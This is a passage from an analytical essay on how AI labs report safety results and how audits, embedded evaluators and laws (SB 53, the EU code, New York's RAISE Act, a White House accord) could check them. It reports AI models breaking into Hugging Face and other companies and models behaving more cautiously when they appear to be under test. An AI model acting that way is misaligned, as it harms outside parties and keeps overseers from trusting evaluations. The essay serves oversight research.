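The score is the sum of weight × rating ÷ 4. Samadi tried the method on OpenAI's promise to publish test results for major deployments. The promise got 3 for what it covers but 2 for evidence about capabilities, because it commits OpenAI to publishing evaluations without describing the methods.

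A well-organised document can still rest on evidence that nobody outside the lab has seen. Samadi therefore rates confidence in the evidence separately, as high, medium or low. The scoring weights are one researcher's judgment, and two readers could easily rate the same claim differently. The method is more useful for finding gaps in a claim than for ranking labs.

### What a bad number costs

All these methods except outside testing depend on what labs publish, which can give labs an incentive to withhold bad results. Anthropic published a 78.6% attack success rate for Opus 4.6 in computer use, while Google gave no absolute rate for Gemini 3. A scorecard that ranked models by their worst published rate would put Opus 4.6 last and either leave Gemini 3 out or treat it as having no failures. Yet those documents contain no evidence that Gemini 3 was harder to attack.

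The result is different under Samadi's rules, because a category that a lab doesn't report on gets little or no credit. A reader might give Anthropic 3 out of 4 for safeguards and remaining risk, because its card contains detailed results and their limits, and give Google 2 for reporting only relative improvements. Anthropic would then get 13.5 of the 18 points and Google 9. These ratings are illustrative, but Google would benefit from reporting less than Anthropic only if the reader rated its report higher.

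VentureBeat praised Anthropic for setting a new baseline and advised buyers to count missing figures against a vendor. But it also used Anthropic's own rates to criticise the company over the Cowork flaw, and it had no such figures for Google. OpenAI did not report on repeated attempts, but this left it less protected than Google because Promptfoo's tests of GPT-5.2 produced a figure.

The AI Safety Index directly rewards disclosure to some extent. Information sharing counts for one sixth of the overall score, so a company that raised its grade there from a D to a B+ would gain about 0.38 points overall, roughly the difference between a C and a C+. The reward is harder to see in risk assessment, where all three leading companies got a C+ even though the Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind's model cards are less detailed than those of the other two.

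OpenAI's treatment in the same domain shows the problem more clearly. It was the only company to disclose how its external tests related to internal use of its models, and it admitted finishing the tests only after a period of broad internal use. The index criticises OpenAI for this and recommends that it assess the risks earlier. The criticism is fair, but the other companies avoided it by not disclosing their timing, and some of them may also have tested late. OpenAI still came out ahead in risk assessment, so the admission can't have lowered its score much.

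A scorecard that rewards only disclosure could give an excellent score to a lab whose model anyone can break. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, for example, a report can get full marks for review by stating that nobody reviewed the work and explaining why. That is sensible for measuring openness, but a scorecard also needs a separate grade for how well the safeguards perform, with missing results marked as unknown rather than zero.

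Another way to avoid the incentive is to test every model, whatever its developer publishes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does this with 17 benchmarks and has reports on 78 models. It keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in training data. For Gemini 4 Neon, which had no entry in Google's list of cards, it reports a 5.7% chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons, compared with 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

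However, Gray Swan works with some of the labs whose models it ranks. A company that tests models from outside also can't measure how well a lab protects its weights or how much misuse its monitoring catches, so a scorecard on those subjects still depends on what the lab discloses.

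## Independent audit and the dispute over trust

Outsiders who can't test a safeguard themselves have to decide how far to trust the lab's reports. An audit would leave them less to take on trust. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outsiders deeper access in September 2026, but critics consider the terms too restrictive.

### Why the reports deserve some trust

Labs publish results that make them look bad. Anthropic published an automated attacker's 56.87% success rate against Fable 5.1, and OpenAI admitted that jailbreak resistance had fallen in GPT-6.2. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports two other damaging admissions. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" in the test during which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said that its models were running without their usual monitoring and classifiers when they broke into three companies.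 A lab determined to hide anything embarrassing would probably not have disclosed these details.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, draws a less favourable conclusion from the same incidents. He told reporters that outsiders can't completely trust labs' descriptions of their models' safety, and that the tests labs publish before a release may not reflect how the labs use the model. OpenAI's admission also came only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. Labs disclose some bad news, but outsiders don't know how much they withhold.

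Outsiders' attempts to jailbreak public models give labs another reason to report accurately. If OpenAI exaggerated how well a public model resists jailbreaks, a testing company could embarrass it within days by breaking the model. Some outsiders also test models before release. In *Strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI writes that it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and that outside teams use their own methods.

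Apollo Research, which has tested several of OpenAI's models, considers this inadequate. It argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most severe risks may come from a model's use inside the company, long before release. Apollo would benefit from the deeper access it recommends, but its argument still holds, because nobody outside a lab can attack a model that only the lab uses.

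Labs also have good reasons for some of their secrecy. Anthropic withholds the details of its threat models because they might encourage or help attackers. Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center, gives another example in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!* (2026). SpaceXAI had invited Tang to help it release a recommendation engine, and publishing the weights alone could have made fraud easier.

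In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors agree that many details should stay confidential, and they conclude that independent experts should examine those details on the public's behalf. This seems right, because the fact that evidence is too dangerous to publish gives readers no reason to believe that it is good.

### Why they also deserve doubt

The simplest reason to doubt the reports is that the labs choose what goes into them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded this about his company's reports in September. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him as saying that they run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

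A lab can mislead readers without writing anything false by reporting only favorable results. Suppose it hires ten red teams, nine find nothing, and the tenth finds a universal jailbreak. If the system card describes only the nine, readers could spot the omission only if they knew how many teams the lab had hired.

Labs also have a commercial interest in the result. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification, where commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. They also argue that self-reporting puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because less careful ones can make similar claims while spending less on safeguards. Commercial interest can also favour honesty, since customers may leave a lab they catch making a false claim, but only if they can check the claim.

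Outsiders cannot see some of the evidence. According to Brundage and colleagues, public documents rarely give enough detail to judge the exact conditions of a test, how far its conclusions generalise, or whether the lab softened or withheld negative findings. A lab can answer this objection by letting a chosen outsider read the full text, as Anthropic did with METR. Readers then have to trust that outsider and know what the lab allowed it to see and publish.

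Together, these arguments support trusting bad news in a lab's report more than good news. Anthropic gains little from overstating how often attackers beat its own model, so the 56.87% figure is credible. A statement that testers found no serious jailbreak is much weaker evidence, because it depends on which tests the lab ran, which it reported and what it counted as serious. The exception is bad news about a model's dangerous abilities, which can also serve as advertising.

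### What current outside assessments lack

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as "rigorous third-party verification" of developers' safety and security claims, and an evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require "deep, secure access to non-public information". A lab that truthfully reported weak safeguards could pass the verification but fail the evaluation.

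They describe outside assessment as it stood in December 2025, and find that it fell well short of this:

- Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users.
- System cards often left out the evaluators' methods and sometimes even their names.
- Evaluators usually worked under confidential contracts, so the public rarely knew the terms.
- Most assessments covered a single moment, and labs often updated their systems without giving outsiders access again.
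- Evaluators concentrated on what models can do, and comparatively few examined safeguards, controls across a whole platform or a company's safety culture.
- Labs took part voluntarily, and evaluators depended on their goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

The shortage of work on safeguards matters most here. If outsiders find that a model can help with cyberattacks, readers still don't know whether the classifiers would block that help.

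Brundage and colleagues also warn about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about one part of it. An auditor who tested only Claude itself would have missed the isolation flaw in Cowork. One who checked the biological classifiers only in Anthropic's public products would have missed that they were off on the contractor platforms.

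Some of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab. All three organizations would probably get more access if labs accepted the proposal, so the recommendations deserve close examination. The description of the gaps is easier to accept, because Staufer and colleagues had found much the same when they scored evaluation reports.

### Four levels of assurance

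An audit can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to permanent inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers know how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, with classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | In three weeks of testing, no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
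| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; unredacted safety cases, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in anything the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; full access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine any decision | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
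| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; hardware checks, logs that reveal tampering, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new ways of evading detection |

The biggest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can find mistakes and carelessness but mostly assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them, while those at the two higher levels test that assumption. Many of the known errors in labs' reports look like honest mistakes, such as Gray Swan's mislabelled "without thinking" runs and the summary of the Fable 5 card that contradicted the card's own analysis. An AAL-2 audit would have had a fair chance of catching both.

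Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. These are small sums for a leading lab, so money alone can't explain why such audits are rare. The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible.

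Explicit levels might also prevent a misunderstanding common in finance, where the public tends to believe that an audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less. A lab could mislead customers in the same way if it wrote "independently audited" in a launch post without giving the level.

### One claim at each level

After Amazon researchers reported a way to get cyber help from Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier and wrote that it blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The four levels would allow increasingly thorough checks of that claim.

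An AAL-1 auditor could run the technique against the product and count the blocks. If about 300 independent attempts all failed, the 3/n bound for zero successes would support a block rate of about 99% or more. A program could make that many attempts quickly. The auditor could then repeat them with the classifier off to find out how many the model would have refused anyway. Testing variations on the technique would be even more informative. But the auditor would have to take Anthropic's word that customers get the same classifier.

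At AAL-2, the auditor could obtain the prompts and logs behind the 99% figure, rerun a sample and look for omitted failures. It could compare statistical patterns in the outputs to help confirm that the tested and deployed models match. It could also use interviews and decision records to learn why Anthropic accepted more false alarms on harmless coding requests. The auditor could then conclude that the figure fairly summarized the company's own test, but not that the classifier was running on every platform.

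An AAL-3 auditor would monitor all deployments, so it should notice if the classifier were off in one of them or if an engineer relaxed its threshold. The auditor's conclusion would lapse when Anthropic made a material change, such as replacing the classifier. At AAL-4, the auditor would also use hardware checks and tamper-evident logs to look for a hidden copy of Fable 5 running without the classifier.

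An AAL-4 audit would be excessive for this claim, since weaker models could already do what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do. A customer would learn most of what they need from an AAL-1 audit with many variations. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation may have done something close to this when it tested the new safeguards.

### Anthropic's offer of access

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities and proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier labs to verify a slowdown. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would itself grant such access, with no end date.

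The terms appear in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, by Jacek Krywko in Scientific American. Evaluators would get access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at the University of Cambridge, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko that a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if it reserves the right to redact in its first proposal. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

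No lab could responsibly let evaluators publish a working jailbreak or the layout of its security systems, so Chiodo's objection goes too far. Edwards identifies the harder problem that almost any internal test result, including an embarrassing one, is proprietary in some sense. The promise not to redact unfavourable findings is therefore hard to enforce unless someone other than Anthropic can judge a disputed passage.

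METR worked under a similar restriction for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Several companies gave it non-public information and access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. This arrangement let METR compare labs using evidence that none of them had published.

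Anthropic requires external evaluations to keep its blocking classifiers on, which limits what outsiders can test. The rule lowers the risk that a test leaks dangerous output and lets evaluators see what customers would get, but it prevents them from finding out how the model behaves if a classifier fails. Brundage and colleagues include the ability to switch classifiers on and off in the typical access for AAL-1, their lowest level, so Anthropic's rule falls short of that level on this point. Under such a rule, SecureBio could not have made its most useful finding about GPT-6.2 Astra.

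### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's offer by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). One principle gives the company time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, where early publication would help attackers, but there is less reason to delay a finding that a lab's tests are poor.

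OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the announcement and some of the assessors' statements.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
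| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

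Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce's staff will work at OpenAI's offices with a few models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff members and decides whether to grant requests for further access.

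Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of non-public information. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models, so the public will learn nothing from its tests about internal use, where Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to arise. A board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, which has authority over the company's managers, will receive the complete report.

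Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish information from discussions with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo finds no record of it, and OpenAI declines to confirm it. Apollo can't publish what the engineer said, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits its conclusions.

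Both organisations can at least disclose how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain the limits on its work "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the agreement. This right is probably the most valuable term for readers, because without it they would have to guess whether the assessors saw everything.

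Critics still consider the access too narrow. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so an employee who wants to report a problem quietly will probably not go to Apollo.

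OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That may happen, since Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. But Altman promised more than a pilot, and Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI was not forced to make, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presents the agreements as part of its voluntary commitments to the White House, which include a year-end deadline for hiring outside auditors.

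EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo may be unable to answer the questions it set out to study. The article doesn't give OpenAI's response to Meinke.

Even with complete access, these assessments would leave many published claims unchecked. OpenAI has focused them on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four is scheduled to verify how often jailbreaks or prompt injections succeed against the models customers use.

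### Objections to audit

Chiodo doubts that access to information is enough. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily". Von Arx similarly argues for interviews, because employees can tell an assessor what the assessor has overlooked. Documents also contain only what somebody chose to write down. If a team habitually ignored a monitor's warnings, its written policy would look the same as a careful team's.

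Close contact with staff creates a different problem. Chiodo warns that auditors who get a badge and a desk and join the Friday drinks start to see employees as friends and find it harder to criticise them. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

It is hard to meet both objections, because the auditors who learn most from employees are also the most likely to befriend them. Labs could make it easier by rotating auditors, or by giving them free access to staff without a permanent place in the office. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which limit how soon people can move between a lab and its auditor. Such rules help prevent bias in auditors who hope for a job at the lab, but not in auditors who have become friends with its staff.

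Financial dependence can also compromise auditors. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI auditors would find such dependence hard to avoid because there are few frontier labs. Anthropic has proposed that the law require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic also suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that developers can't pick the most lenient one.

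Goodfire is an example of how close the ties between an assessor and a lab can get. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Mowshowitz still thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. The assessment's focus on helping OpenAI's own researchers supports that view.

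Finding enough qualified people is also difficult. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because the auditors can't assess work that none of them understands. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor hire specialist subcontractors, for instance in biosafety or information security. This would let several labs' auditors share the same experts, but it wouldn't increase the number of experts.

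Audits must also keep up with releases. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days. A four-month audit of Fable 5 that began at its release in June would have ended after its successor went on sale.

Gomez and colleagues suggest auditing some parts of a lab more often than others. Findings about a model go out of date quickly, as new jailbreaks appear and the model changes. Findings about logging and access controls stay accurate for longer, and findings about who can stop a release last longest. An auditor could therefore review a lab's decision-making once a year and test only its models and classifiers frequently.

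They also propose that labs set up internal audit, a function common in banks and listed companies. Internal auditors report to the board instead of the managers whose work they check. They can see more than an outsider with less risk of leaks, but they are less independent, especially if they are employees. An internal audit might well have found that Anthropic's classifiers were off on the contractor platforms. It would do less than an outside audit to convince a sceptical public, because the public would again be relying on the company's account of itself.

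### Whether the tested system is the one in use

Even an independent auditor with good access can draw the wrong conclusion if a model behaves differently during a test. In August 2026, Transluce reported that frontier models change their behaviour depending on whom they take the user to be. Krywko reports that the researchers kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's identity. When the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

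The effects were small on average, so they don't justify dismissing existing test results. But they could make a model look safer in a test than in ordinary use, and an assessor who works inside a lab on the lab's own devices might easily pass for an employee. The effect is also becoming harder to detect. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they recognised the user, but this is no longer visible in newer ones, according to Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce.

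Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt is less convinced, because looking at random interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. Samples from ordinary use can show whether the model behaves as it did in tests, while deliberate tests can cover rare and dangerous requests that a random sample would probably miss.

Tang points out that outsiders can't even confirm that the system described in a system card is the one they are using, or that a published transcript is complete. The same model name can refer to different models on different days. Software developers can already solve part of this problem by publishing a file's hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters it. Users can then check that they have the version others inspected.

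Tang proposes three steps for AI models:

1. The lab publishes a hash with each deployed version as part of the model's name.
2. It runs the tests for the system card in a protected computing environment that produces a complete record nobody can alter.
3. It deposits an identical copy of the model with a third party, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are at least as capable in every area of risk.

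The last step would let people verify old claims without giving attackers a dangerous model too early. The second step would also help with honest errors such as Gray Swan's mislabelled runs, as long as the record included the settings.

To show that customers have the protection described in a system card, a hash would have to cover the classifiers, their settings and the fallback rules as well as the model's weights. A lab can leave the model unchanged and still weaken the product's safeguards by relaxing a classifier's threshold or sending blocked requests to a different fallback model. Labs adjust these safeguards often, sometimes for good reasons such as a new jailbreak, so each adjustment would need a new hash and a statement of which earlier test results still apply.

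## What laws and government agreements require

Labs had published system cards for years before January 2026, when California's SB 53 became the first American law to require them. The European Union also has rules, New York's rules take effect in January 2027, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026.

Laws and government agreements can require a lab to publish information about its safeguards, to be truthful in it, and to have someone else check it. A lab can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

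| Regime | Publish | Be truthful | Have it checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Not required, but large labs must disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| EU code of practice | A full report to the regulator, and sometimes a public summary | Fines for misleading the regulator | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions |
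| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Not required |
| White House accord | A plan for controls, but no test results | Nothing specific | An external auditor |

### What California makes labs disclose

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

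Every developer of such a model must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. The report must include basic information such as a way to contact the developer, the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps taken under the framework. A system card that contains all this meets the requirement. The law doesn't mention attack success rates or specify how detailed a summary must be.

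Much of what labs report about safeguards falls outside the law because it doesn't concern catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. A lab therefore doesn't have to disclose how often a hidden instruction gets its model to send somebody's passport number to a stranger. Google DeepMind published its 94.6% figure voluntarily, and the law wouldn't require it to do so today.

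SB 53's definition leaves out information that is already public in a similar form, but only if the source is something "other than a foundation model", such as a textbook. Another chatbot's answer wouldn't count. This matters because labs often argue that weaker models could produce the same results, as Anthropic showed when it played down the Amazon researchers' findings about Fable 5.

Labs may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, which requires more than a general notice at the front of a report. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, and the state could request it in a lawsuit.

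### False statements and what they cost

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. It also bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

That exemption would probably cover many of the known errors in labs' reports. Anthropic's February 2026 rating of chemical and biological risk overlooked that classifiers were inactive on its contractor platforms, but a court would have to ask whether Anthropic believed the rating and had reasonable grounds for it. A lab that deliberately left out its only successful red team would find it much harder to claim good faith.

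The state would first have to find out about the omission, and the law's protection of employees may help more with that than its reporting rules. A developer can't use a contract to stop staff who work on critical safety risks from telling the Attorney General about a violation if they have reasonable cause to believe it happened. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous way to report problems internally.

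Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. For a leading lab it is a trivial sum, roughly the price of one moderately thorough audit. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing it.

### Trust without much verification

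California twice came close to requiring outside audits. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required third-party audits of safeguards before release, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework* (2025) reports that an earlier draft of SB 53 also had a section on independent audits. In the enacted law, the section with that number is about keeping definitions up to date.

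The remaining requirement is only to disclose. A large developer must explain its approach to using third parties and state how much they were involved in assessing each model. A developer that involved no third parties can comply by saying so.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without third-party verification, the state might enforce the law only against fairly egregious violations. This seems right for test results, because although anyone can notice a missing report, only someone with inside knowledge would notice that a lab left out its worst result.

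*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the legislature drew on for SB 53, recommended an approach of "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, says that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The study defends the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy without waiting for a disaster.

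The first half of that description fits the enacted text better than the second. State bodies receive incident reports, employees' complaints and, by default every three months, confidential summaries of the risks from models that labs use internally. But the law doesn't set up a programme of state testing or inspection. Singer and colleagues themselves conclude that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their study has some ties to the industry, since one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

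California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if they cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July without injuring anyone, so unless the exception applied, OpenAI probably had no duty under SB 53 to report the break-in. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law, and the public will get only anonymised, aggregated information once a year, starting in January 2027.

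### The European code

The EU goes further on outside checks. Companies can follow its voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether they sign the code or not. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Under that chapter, a lab sends the EU's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report explains why the lab considers the risks acceptable, how it tested the model and which safeguards it uses. The lab can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and supplies an interim version. It can redact the AI Office's copy only where national security law requires it.

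Labs must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. They can skip this if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the process. They can also skip it if they looked for evaluators early on, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find suitable ones, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

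The first exception makes sense for a small variant of an existing model, but the lab initially decides whether a model qualifies. Labs could turn the exception into a large loophole by using it for every new release they consider a modest improvement. The second exception reflects a shortage of evaluators and should become harder to invoke as more evaluators start operating.

Under the code, the public gets much less information than the regulator. A lab has to publish a summary of its model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards if published. The best evidence labs produce under the code may therefore never appear in a system card.

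Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving the Commission misleading information in response to a request. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which is 600 times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, which is much closer to verification than anything in SB 53.

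### New York's amended RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

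Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that New York's amended RAISE Act closely tracks California's SB 53, with a few important differences. Large developers must publish a safety framework and may not make false statements about it, but they don't need an outside audit. As in California, revenue now determines which developers count as large. The earlier definition used computing power instead, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

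Enforcement is the difference most likely to matter. The law creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to administer it. According to Davis Polk, both this office and the Attorney General can enforce parts of the law against large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine says the department also gets broad power to write rules. It could use that power to specify what a useful summary of test results contains, which California's law leaves to the labs. When Hochul first signed the Act, her office said the maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

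### How the rules change the documents

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from models that commit sabotage or escape control. It explains how Anthropic tests for dangerous capabilities, protects its model weights and responds to incidents.

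Much of Anthropic's SB 53 framework was already in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy behind its ASL-3 protections. Anthropic kept both documents. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, but not for breaking a separate voluntary policy.

This gives every lab a reason to make its firmest promises in the voluntary document and to word the binding one loosely. A framework that commits a lab to "appropriate" safeguards is very hard to violate. The law makes it somewhat harder for a lab to weaken its framework quietly, because the lab must publish any materially changed version, with a justification, within 30 days. But the law sets no standard for the justification.

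In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards against misaligned behaviour. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required these safeguards because OpenAI was treating the model as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. The accusation was not an enforcement action. If a lab can settle such a dispute by explaining what it meant, the duty to follow its own framework does little to constrain it.

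Missing disclosures are easier to spot, but they don't prove a violation either. For example, Google DeepMind's list of model cards doesn't include Gemini 4 Neon, but SB 53 would have required a report only if the model exceeded the computing threshold and was either new or substantially modified. Google could also have published the required information somewhere else. Outsiders usually can't check whether a model exceeded the threshold, because labs seldom disclose how much computing power they used.

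### The White House accord

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Newsday (2026) reported that developers take part voluntarily. The framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it. Unless the criteria are public, readers can't tell what it means that a model was reviewed.

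The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed the two-page document with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into systems in unintended ways
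2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems

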